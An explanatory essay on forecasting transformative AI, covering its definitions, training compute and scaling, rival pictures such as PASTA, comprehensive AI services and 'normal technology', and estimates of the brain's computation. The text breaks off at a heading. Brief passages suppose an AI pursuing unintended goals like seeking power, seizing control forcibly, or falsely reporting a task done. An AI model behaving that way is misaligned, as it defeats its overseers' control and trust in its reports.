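# Forecasting transformative AI: what kind of AI analysts expect, and how they date it

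## What is transformative AI, and what must a forecast of it specify?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters usually express their view of when it will arrive as a timeline, a probability distribution over dates, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model for producing such timelines in 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the practical threshold was a chance of some tens of percent that transformative AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years. Above that threshold, her employer would put more money into reducing the risks of AI, and could aim it at existing institutions and technical methods. If the technology were at least 40 years off, slower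 projects such as broad education would look better, since the researchers who mattered might still be children or not yet born.

### Where the term comes from

Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, also gave the field its term. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgment, he added a longer definition, under which any one of these would count:

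- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

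Karnofsky called even this version "far from precise", and pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other.

He defined the term by effect because he was choosing causes to fund, and cared about how many people a development would affect and how deeply. The definition does not depend on whether a machine has feelings or thinks as people do. Cotra gave Filan much the same explanation, saying that the wording let her colleagues avoid arguments about whether an AI could love, or whether it would be one unified program or many.

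In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant the "4th industrial revolution" of business writing, which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

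Older terms instead describe what the AI can do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, though authors draw the line in different places. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, counts as AGI any system or collection of systems that can do virtually all human cognitive tasks. He includes the mental part of manual work, such as when a plumber takes in the sight and sound of the problem, chooses a plan and decides each action second by second. "High-level machine intelligence", a phrase from surveys of AI researchers, has had at least two meanings. In the 2014 survey that Karnofsky cites, it meant AI able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, it meant machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human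 workers. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes that all these older notions focus concern on systems that are human-like or sufficiently general.

Transformative AI is mostly a looser category than artificial general intelligence. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might transform the world even if it were poor at much else. Karnofsky wanted to include such systems partly because they add to the ways transformative AI could arrive, and his estimate of when it would arrive depended on there being many ways.

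### A measurable version

Cotra quantified the comparison with the Industrial Revolution by defining transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, at about 30% a year instead of about 3%. The economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives her threshold as a range of 20–30% a year.

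Economic history suggests that Cotra's threshold is about the right size. Using David Roodman's data set, Davidson puts the doubling time of the world economy at 223 years in 1820, 83 in 1870 and 33 in 1913. Growth therefore became about seven times faster over the century in which industry spread. Cotra's threshold requires a slightly larger speedup, from a far higher base.

For modelling she narrowed the idea again, to a *transformative model*, meaning a single trained AI model that would bring about the transition if people ran many copies of it everywhere. Her reference point was a virtual worker that could do anything a person can do remotely, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She thought such a worker would be enough, and perhaps slightly more than was needed, since a model with some superhuman skills and some gaps might also be enough.

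### Training, compute and scaling

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large webs of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers are called *parameters*. *Training* is the process of setting these parameters. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, illustrates it with AlphaZero, a program that started with random moves and mastered chess by playing against itself. After each game, the software strengthened some connections in the network and weakened others, so that the network associated positions like the winner's more strongly with winning. After a very large number of games, the network could judge positions well, and it kept that ability without further training.

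Many forecasts rest on the total amount of this arithmetic. One operation, such as a multiplication, is a *FLOP*. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) explains that in the simplest designs, each parameter accounts for roughly one multiplication and one addition every time the network processes an input. A toy network with 1,000 parameters therefore uses about 2,000 FLOP per input. Processing a million inputs takes about 2 billion FLOP, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 billion more. The toy network's *training compute*, the total FLOP used to train it, is then about 6 billion.

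Real models are much bigger, so forecasters count in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. Epoch AI, a research organisation that published a guide to Cotra's model in 2022, put the training compute of Google's language model PaLM at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, where 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations each second. Davidson mentions a chip that performed about 10^14 FLOP/s and rented for a dollar an hour. One such chip would need almost 800 years to do PaLM's training, and 10,000 of them, running without waste, would need about a month. Cotra told Filan that her estimates of the compute needed for a transformative model were so uncertain that they spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

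Researchers can extrapolate from small models to large ones because of *scaling laws*, regular relationships between a model's size, its training data, its compute and its performance. Cotra assumes that the data a model needs grows as K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters and K and α are constants that researchers estimate from theory and experiment. If α is 0.8, a model with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 times the data. Each piece of data also takes ten times as much compute to process, so training takes about 63 times the compute.

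Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and this reduction over time is called *algorithmic progress*. Epoch AI cites a study of image recognition in which efficiency rose 44-fold between 2012 and 2018, so the same result took 1/44 as much compute. Forecasters often combine this gain with the growth in hardware as *effective compute*, which Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's work defines as software multiplied by physical compute. If one FLOP with 2025 software does the work of ten with 2020 software, and developers also use 100 times as many FLOP, effective compute has risen 1,000-fold, or three orders of magnitude.

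An invented example shows how a forecaster turns such quantities into a date. Suppose training a transformative model would take 10^30 FLOP with 2020 software. Software that was ten times more efficient would cut that to 10^29 FLOP. At the rental price Davidson quotes, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP, so the training run would cost about $280 billion. If chips then became ten times cheaper, the cost would fall to $28 billion, and the forecaster would estimate when some developer would be willing to pay that.

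### What a date leaves open

A forecast of transformative AI must specify which capability counts, as well as a year. Karnofsky later concentrated on PASTA, his name for AI that automates all the human work needed to advance science and technology. This threshold differs from one based on half of the world's wages and from Davidson's "virtually all" cognitive tasks. A forecast must also define what it means for AI to be able to perform a task. Davidson says that AI can "readily perform" a task only if adapting the workflow would be profitable and would take organisations less than a year once they made it a priority. He defines shares such as "20% of cognitive tasks" by weighting tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020. He also distinguishes performing a task from automating it, because a system able to do half of all cognitive work would replace few people if there were only enough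 chips to run one copy.

A forecast must also specify which event its date marks. Cotra's model gives the year in which a developer could afford the compute to train a transformative model, and she used it as a stand-in for the year transformative AI would arrive. She told Filan that transformative AI could come earlier, if several specialised models transformed the economy before anyone could afford a single general one, or later, if developers could afford the compute but still lacked the right data and training environments. Popular accounts tend to merge the two dates. In his guide to her method, part of Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky says readers can "roughly" read her chart as the probability that transformative AI is developed by a given year.

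The gap between the system existing and the economy changing may be longer. Davidson argues that regulation, safety concerns or slow adoption could hold back a capable AI for decades, and that physical inputs could limit its effect even after adoption. In his growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, similarly finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks. Davidson also describes the reverse case, in which regulation keeps AI out of the economy until a system with its own goals forcibly takes power, with no earlier sign in growth figures. Muehlhauser meant something else by transformative AI within a few decades, namely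 that the impact would by then be more or less locked in, even if it had not yet arrived. Two analysts who agreed about every technical fact could therefore publish dates many years apart, depending on which event they chose to date.

A forecast must also specify its assumptions. Cotra's compute model assumes that developers keep scaling up networks broadly like those of 2020 and, as Epoch AI notes, leaves out new computing paradigms and outside shocks. A forecast's probabilities also depend on whether it assumes that transformative AI will arrive by a certain date. Epoch AI reports Cotra's probabilities as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Conditioning the same forecast on arrival before 2100 raises the probability of arrival by 2050 to 60% and moves the median to about 2046, without any new evidence about AI.

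### Is the idea too vague to forecast?

In his 2021 series Karnofsky used a shorter definition, AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". A reader objected in the online discussion that nobody could settle a forecast stated in those terms, because too many things might count. The reader also found the comparison with the Industrial Revolution unsatisfactory. By the reader's figures, the world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840 but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, when one superpower also fell and another rose. Since that later growth depended on software, one could claim that transformative AI, or at least transformative software, is already here.

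Karnofsky conceded that the concept was vague and, as it stood, unsuitable for professional forecasters. He thought it pointed at something important that he had found no better way to describe, and that Cotra's definition fleshed it out reasonably well. The critic asked why a concept unsuitable for forecasters should be suitable for a series about forecasting one number.

The growth threshold rules out the claim that the transition has already happened. Thirtyfold growth in 80 years means a doubling about every 16 years, while Cotra requires one every two and a half years. The threshold also makes it easier to say what caused the change. Davidson expects growth to stay steady or slow down without advanced AI or a handful of other breakthroughs, so a tenfold acceleration with no rival explanation would be strong evidence that AI caused it, despite the critic's doubt that anyone could credit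 a boom to software when many factors contribute.

The critic is also right that a growth test could miss a transformation. An economy could grow at 1% a year for 150 years and still end in a world that AI had remade, with its values fixed for good. Cotra's definition allows for AI that is transformative without literally producing the growth, and it describes what a model would do if people used it everywhere. Both provisions make the definition fairer but harder to check, because national accounts record only how people actually used a system. Growth figures also lag behind capabilities, as Davidson warns, so anyone waiting for them could learn years late whether AI had become transformative.

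Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have chosen the same biological comparisons under a somewhat different definition. If so, her dates depend little on the exact threshold. The definition matters more to someone judging afterwards whether she was right, or planning for a particular kind of system. Cotra acknowledged to Filan that the definition isn't concrete, and said that when she and her colleagues discussed strategy they pictured something more specific: one deep-learning model, or a cluster of similar ones, automating enough tasks to speed up growth by the amount the definition requires.

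## What kinds of AI have analysts thought could transform the world?

Cotra and her colleagues had in mind a single model or cluster. Analysts have also pictured an automated research workforce, a large set of bounded services, a system that could do any remote worker's job, and ordinary tools that spread slowly through the economy.

### PASTA, an automated research workforce

In August 2021, Karnofsky proposed PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, which could be one AI system or a collection. It would have to read the literature, come up with ideas, design experiments and manufacturing processes, and catch mistakes. AI that did all this would qualify even if it could not teach a school class or manage a restaurant, so Karnofsky thought something narrower than AGI would be enough to transform the world.

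Karnofsky argued that human population growth limits innovation, because people still do some indispensable parts of it, even with help from computers. Software that did those parts would remove the limit, because it could make copies of itself, some of them temporary, and run them at different speeds. The copies could then work on the technology behind PASTA itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that a cluster of chips runs 10,000 artificial researchers, who find a way to do the same work with half the computation. The same chips can now run 20,000 researchers, who have more ideas, including ways to save more computation. He expected this loop to produce explosive progress, and technologies as consequential as digital people, which are computer copies of human minds.

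The loop does not require superhuman intelligence. Karnofsky thought PASTA might edit its own "mind" and rapidly become more capable, but he held that it would only need to be as good as people at making more PASTA. It would have to do *all* the necessary work, though, because if a person still had to approve every experiment, extra copies would mostly wait for approval.

A reader objected that the definition sets no minimum size for the speedup. The reader argued that, by the standards of earlier scientists, computers already do most of the calculation, illustration and simulation in research, yet growth has not exploded. Going from 90% to 99% automation could also take years at familiar growth rates. Karnofsky answered that enough automation would make progress dramatically faster than ever before, though he granted that this was neither self-evident nor tightly proven. The reader's history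 is consistent with Karnofsky's account, since he expects slow growth while people remain the bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about what happens once research has no human steps left. Even then, experiments would take time and equipment would cost money, so the size of the speedup remains uncertain.

Karnofsky explained how developers might train PASTA by starting with a deliberately impractical version. An AI plays a game called "cause scientific and technological advancement", in which its moves include downloading papers and designing experiments. A panel of people watches and rates how quickly the work advances science, and training strengthens whatever earned high ratings. He expected real developers to take several shortcuts:

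- **Separate roles.** Different AIs learn to write papers, design manufacturing processes or criticise blueprints, using data from people who already do those jobs.
- **AI judges.** One AI learns to recognise original ideas and another learns to find errors. Their verdicts then train a third AI to write papers that are both original and correct. Later citations could train the judge of originality.
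- **AI managers.** Once AIs can fill the main roles, others learn to allocate and oversee their work.
- **General learning skills first.** An AI uses huge numbers of examples to learn how to study a textbook or brainstorm. It then picks up a particular science from far fewer examples, as a student does.

He expected companies to build many systems for their own commercial reasons, rather than as one planned project. Eventually, a set of those systems would be able to do everything in research that used to need a person. PASTA could therefore arrive without a launch date, or without anyone having set out to build it.

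Karnofsky also thought PASTA could transform the world by pursuing objectives its designers never intended. For instance, if a system's successes in training usually came with control over more electric power, it might start to seek electric power for its own sake. Its designers might not notice the unintended objective until the system had become quite powerful.

### One model, copied everywhere

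Cotra's transformative model has to come from a single training process, so a group of specialised AIs that automated all of science would count as PASTA but not as a transformative model. Her model also has to be useful across the economy, while PASTA needs only research skills. It needs no body, and its effect would come from the number of copies people could run.

The two kinds of AI overlap a good deal in practice. Scientists and engineers do much of their work at a computer, so a model that matched Cotra's virtual worker could do most of their reading, design and analysis. People or robots would still have to handle the laboratory equipment.

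A single model is easier to forecast because a forecaster can estimate how much compute its training requires and compare that with what developers can afford. A collection of systems that different companies trained for different purposes has no single compute requirement, so Cotra's calculation depends on her choice of a single model.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed picturing advanced AI as comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, rather than as a single general system. A service is a task, such as translating a document or designing a chip, that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. Earlier studies of superintelligence usually imagined an *agent*, a system that acts in the world in pursuit of goals, and often one that rewrote its own code to become more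 capable.

No single system in CAIS needs general ability, because CAIS includes services that develop new services. When a client wants something that no existing system can do, the development services interpret the request, ask for clarification and suggest designs. They then build and test a new system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Drexler avoided the term AGI because people who use it usually mean an agent, according to *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), EA Global's transcript of one of his talks. He intended "comprehensive" in CAIS to convey the breadth that "general" conveys in AGI.

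Drexler's argument for full automation assumes that advances in AI let developers automate every human task, a little at a time. Because AI research consists of human tasks, the same advances will gradually automate it, which will produce further advances. The tasks involved, such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips, are only loosely connected, and none requires competence at everything. Separate systems can therefore do them, and combining them all in one agent would only make the engineering harder. Drexler cited programs from 2017 that searched for better network designs, and he expected people to keep deciding what such programs should search through for some time.

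The systems could also work without learning on the job. Drexler observed that an expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories would still be an expert, and a developer can likewise release a trained AI as a fixed product. Broad knowledge also would not give a system broad goals. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal of chemistry and history, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

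CAIS would be transformative because it would eventually cover nearly every task, and because automated research could improve the services very quickly. Drexler expected people to build many agents as products too, but thought that if self-modifying, open-ended agents appeared at all, the world would already have highly capable services.

In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, Drexler (2019) called the framework mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive. As a description of the future, it depends on his claim that open-ended agents would offer little that services could not. That claim is doubtful, because an owner who wants more money has a use for an agent that finds its own ways to earn it with almost no supervision, and separate services are a poor substitute. Drexler accepted that competition would push people to give AI control of fast, tactical decisions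 in markets and war, but he thought they would keep the strategic decisions, which leave more time to check an AI's advice.

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Four years later, Drexler thought his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. A single language model can translate, write code and comment on a doctor's treatment plan, so developers no longer need a separate network for each service. In this respect, the technology has moved closer to what Cotra described. Drexler's division of labour could still describe how companies organise the work, with many copies of one model each doing a bounded task.

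### A stand-in for any remote worker

Another possible threshold is whether AI could replace anyone who works through a computer. Cotra applied this standard to a single model, but it can apply to any number of models. A demanding version appears in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by two camps that Asterisk published in November 2025. One camp, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. The other, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had written "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that predicts slow change.

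The joint statement describes "humans in the cloud", which it also calls strong AGI. These systems could learn, adapt to new situations, work autonomously and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans. They could do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. This is a more demanding standard than Cotra's for a virtual worker, which only has to be about as good as a person. Neither needs a body or abilities beyond those of the best people.

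When a machine takes over one task, people usually move to another, and the tasks that remain limit how fast output can grow. Both camps expected this pattern to hold before strong AGI, including in AI research. Strong AGI would be transformative because it would end this pattern. It would by definition be better than people at moving to new tasks, so people would have no advantage left in the work they moved to.

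Reliability is a large part of the threshold. A human travel agent may book a flight at an inconvenient hour, but does not send a customer to London instead of Paris and report the job done. Asterisk reports that none of the five would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also thought it possible that a single AI system would match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Benchmarks usually measure average performance on well-defined problems, while an employer also has to worry about the worst mistake. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen still thought some benchmarks were important evidence about the automation of AI research, but Narayanan and Kapoor gave them much less weight.

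### Many tools, slowly adopted

In their April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, mostly over decades and through many different applications. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that the effects would be gradual even if capabilities continued to advance rapidly, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI.

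Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lays out the four stages of their account. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and individuals and firms adopt the products. Finally, organisations change their procedures and structures, and laws and norms change too. Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of language models, which companies build into code editors. Individuals then use the editors to make simple apps, and the last stage is extremely personalised software. Each stage has its own speed limit, and experience from the later stages feeds back into research.

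Much of the essay's evidence comes from high-stakes uses. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the main reply to the essay, quotes the essay's survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. The essay also describes a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars show how safety slows learning. AlphaZero could improve in hours by playing against itself, while cars needed more than two decades of cautious driving to go through a similar cycle of improving technology and data.

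Hospitals can also adopt AI without replacing people. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. The clinic had still hired 55% more radiologists since 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction.

Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote the reply for AI Futures Project. He argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it installs a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan without anyone's approval. AI spreads this way because it is general and resembles a human assistant, so people can consult it as a lawyer consults a paralegal. He cited a study in which 76% of doctors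 used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

AI as Normal Technology cited a different figure, from an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys' results are so far apart that the surveys probably measured different things, and neither measured how much patients' treatment changed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that access to a tool is a poor measure of its use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. Similarly, their original essay reported that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

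Alexander also disputed the proposed limits on how fast AI can learn. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, he argued, so learning to drive need not take two decades. He attributed the difference to data efficiency, the amount a learner gets from each example, and saw no reason why AI could not eventually match or exceed people at it. This is a fair answer to the driving example, but it is less convincing for drug trials or economic policy, where even an excellent learner may have to wait for the result of an experiment.

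Alexander's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, so slow adoption in hospitals would matter little. AI companies are lightly regulated and good at using their own products. He argued that if AI let them build superintelligence, they could use it to overcome obstacles elsewhere, such as by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that AI cannot remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design, but they acknowledged that self-improving AI would make it more likely that their whole thesis was wrong. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether AI automates research before most other work.

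The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. In the joint statement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if people developed and deployed it within the next decade. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory could build strong AGI just by scaling up language models, because they think it would need long contact with the real world.

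Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI could, in the long run, automate most cognitive tasks, as industry automated most physical ones, with people left to control the AI and decide how to use it. That change would arguably be comparable to the Industrial Revolution, which is Karnofsky's standard, even if growth never came near Cotra's 30% a year. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that "normal" is the wrong word for machines that can substitute for people in much of what they do. *AI is not normal technology* adds that AI can break with past technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. Narayanan and Kapoor say they meant only that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that technologies can be sorted into normal and abnormal ones. Read that way, their view conflicts with a forecast of sudden change but not with every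 forecast of transformative AI.

### Recognising each kind of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that the concept of AGI is so imprecise that people might not know whether someone had built it, even after the fact. Each observation in the table follows from its definition and concerns work that people could watch AI do or fail to do. Only Cotra's includes a growth rate.

| Kind of AI | Threshold | Proponent | Observation that would show it had arrived |
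|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | One system or many can do all the human work needed to advance science and technology | Karnofsky | Research fields keep making discoveries, and AI keeps improving, with no person doing any of the research |
| Transformative model | Copies of one trained model, used everywhere, would raise world growth to about 30% a year | Cotra | One model does most remote jobs at about human cost or less, and growth accelerates towards that rate as people adopt it |
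| Comprehensive AI services | Services together cover nearly every task, including the development of new services | Drexler | Clients in almost any field describe a new task, and AI services build, test and maintain a system for it under human guidance |
| Remote worker ("strong AGI") | AI matches top humans at virtually everything, including learning, adapting and working autonomously | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Employers hand over open-ended remote jobs without redesigning them, and the AI's worst mistakes are no worse than a good employee's |
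| Normal technology | No single threshold; many applications gradually change how people work | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI's share of working hours rises over decades as organisations and laws adapt, and more people work at supervising AI |

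## How much computation does a brain do, and why did forecasters start there?

Most of these definitions measure AI against human workers, and the human brain is the only working example of such general ability. Scientists can also estimate its size. It has roughly 100 billion *neurons*, cells that send one another electrical and chemical signals through 10^14 to 10^15 junctions called *synapses*. Forecasters could convert those numbers into a rate of computation, then estimate when computers that fast would become affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the classic forecasts of this kind, long before Cotra built her model.

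### Scaling up from the retina

In the early 1970s, Moravec was trying to give a computer simple stereoscopic vision, but the mainframe he used was far too slow. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take about a trillion operations per second, while AI researchers' computers at the time performed about a million.

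He made a more careful estimate for his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, using the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye. Researchers understood fairly well what the retina does, and robot vision programs already did some of the same things. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the calculation as it stood in his later book, *Robot*:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image.
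2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching all of it would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

In 1988 he had scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and that change alone made the estimate ten times higher.

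Moravec dated his forecast by extrapolating the historical fall in the price of computing. In the mid-1980s, a workstation that did a million operations per second cost tens of thousands of dollars, so he needed about ten million times as much computing for a similar price. He had calculated in 1974 that transistors became 100 times cheaper every decade. At that rate, the improvement would take 35 years, until about 2020. He remembers forecasting that a $10,000 computer would have the power of a brain by about 2020 or 2030. By the time of *Robot*, his estimate of the power needed was ten times higher, but prices had begun to fall faster, and he expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) similarly expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

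Moravec checked the result against chess. Machines had matched a world champion with about 1/30 of the computing power he attributed to a human brain. He thought Garry Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, so the two figures agreed. This check is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and other fractions would have sounded just as plausible.

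Moravec sometimes expected human-level AI to arrive later than the hardware for it. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected computers running at the same 10^14 instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about two decades after his date for the cheap hardware.

### Kurzweil's figures

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) includes Kurzweil's estimates in its review of the literature. In 1999, Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations per second each to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005, he also scaled up from models of particular brain regions, much as Moravec had done. One simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, needed about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, this came to 10^15. He also derived an estimate of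 10^14 from work on how people locate sounds.

He estimated up to 10^19 for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular personality, because he assumed that every signal crossing a synapse would take 1,000 calculations to simulate. His estimates in a single book therefore differed by a factor of up to 100,000, depending on how much biological detail he thought a computer would have to copy.

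### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. He compared this to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs by studying the only existing bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

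He gave most weight to what he called the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it takes to model the brain's own signals. A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold. The resulting *spike* travels along a fibre to the neuron's synapses, where it can release chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron. In the simplest model, each synapse's strength is a fixed number, and an arriving spike adds that number to the next neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP.

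Carlsmith also needed the average rate of spikes. Some earlier forecasters had assumed 100 a second. But each spike uses energy, and Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. AI Impacts, a research project, had suggested 0.1 to 2 a second, and Carlsmith used 0.1 to 1. At those rates, Kurzweil's 1999 estimate would have been between 10^13 and 10^14 calculations per second.

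Carlsmith's high estimate allows 100 FLOP per spike. This covers a published estimate of 40 FLOP for modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, with a margin for other complications. The low and high rows of the table are his, and the middle row is the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

| Case | Synapses | Spikes per synapse per second | FLOP per spike | Total FLOP/s |
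|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| Middle | 3 × 10^14 | 0.3 | 10 | about 10^15 |
| High | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |

With AI Impacts' top rate of two spikes a second, the high total would double to 2 × 10^17.

A model of the brain also has to compute when each neuron fires. This can add substantially to the total even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least 1,000 to one, because a simulation may need to update each neuron 1,000 times a second, while a typical synapse receives no more than about one spike per second. Carlsmith found that modelling each neuron as a very simple unit, of the sort common in artificial neural networks, would take about 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain if the simulation updated each unit every 10 milliseconds. A model by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many known firing patterns takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15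 FLOP/s in total. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, would take about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought this level of detail was probably more than the brain's abilities required.

He allowed roughly another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which changes the strength of synapses. The standard way of training artificial networks about doubles the computation needed to run them, and several experts thought an allowance of this size was reasonable for the brain too. He added nothing for the brain's other signals, such as hormone-like chemicals that drift between cells, because most of them are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. His overall range therefore stayed at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The separate calculations agree partly because he did not make them independently; he started from one FLOP per spike and noted how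 much would fit within a factor of 100.

### How far off could the count be?

The largest doubt about firing is how much computation happens in the *dendrites*, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. If dendrites only pass signals along, the neuron simply adds its inputs. If they combine signals in more complicated ways, each neuron may do much more computation. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the branching shape of dendrites limits the extra computation. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a ten-FLOP threshold uses 1,010 FLOP. Giving it ten branches, each with its own threshold, raises the total only to 1,120.

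By contrast, a study by Beniaguev and colleagues suggested a higher estimate. They trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The network needed seven layers and, by Carlsmith's estimate, used about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, which would come to about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for all the neurons in the brain. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith found the result suggestive but not strong evidence, since it was new and unpublished, and Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough for the full neuron model too.

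The method can also give answers that are far too high. Carlsmith imagined someone applying it to a V100, an Nvidia chip for AI, without knowing how the chip worked. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and ticks about 10^9 times a second, so assuming one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Neurons may also be the wrong level to count at, because large groups of them often seem to represent the same few quantities. Carlsmith found the reasons for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones.

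Experts disagree partly because some assume that simple models are adequate until an experiment shows otherwise, while others assume that biological detail matters until someone shows it can be left out. This is hard to settle because, for most parts of the brain, nobody knows what task the neurons perform.

### Three other methods

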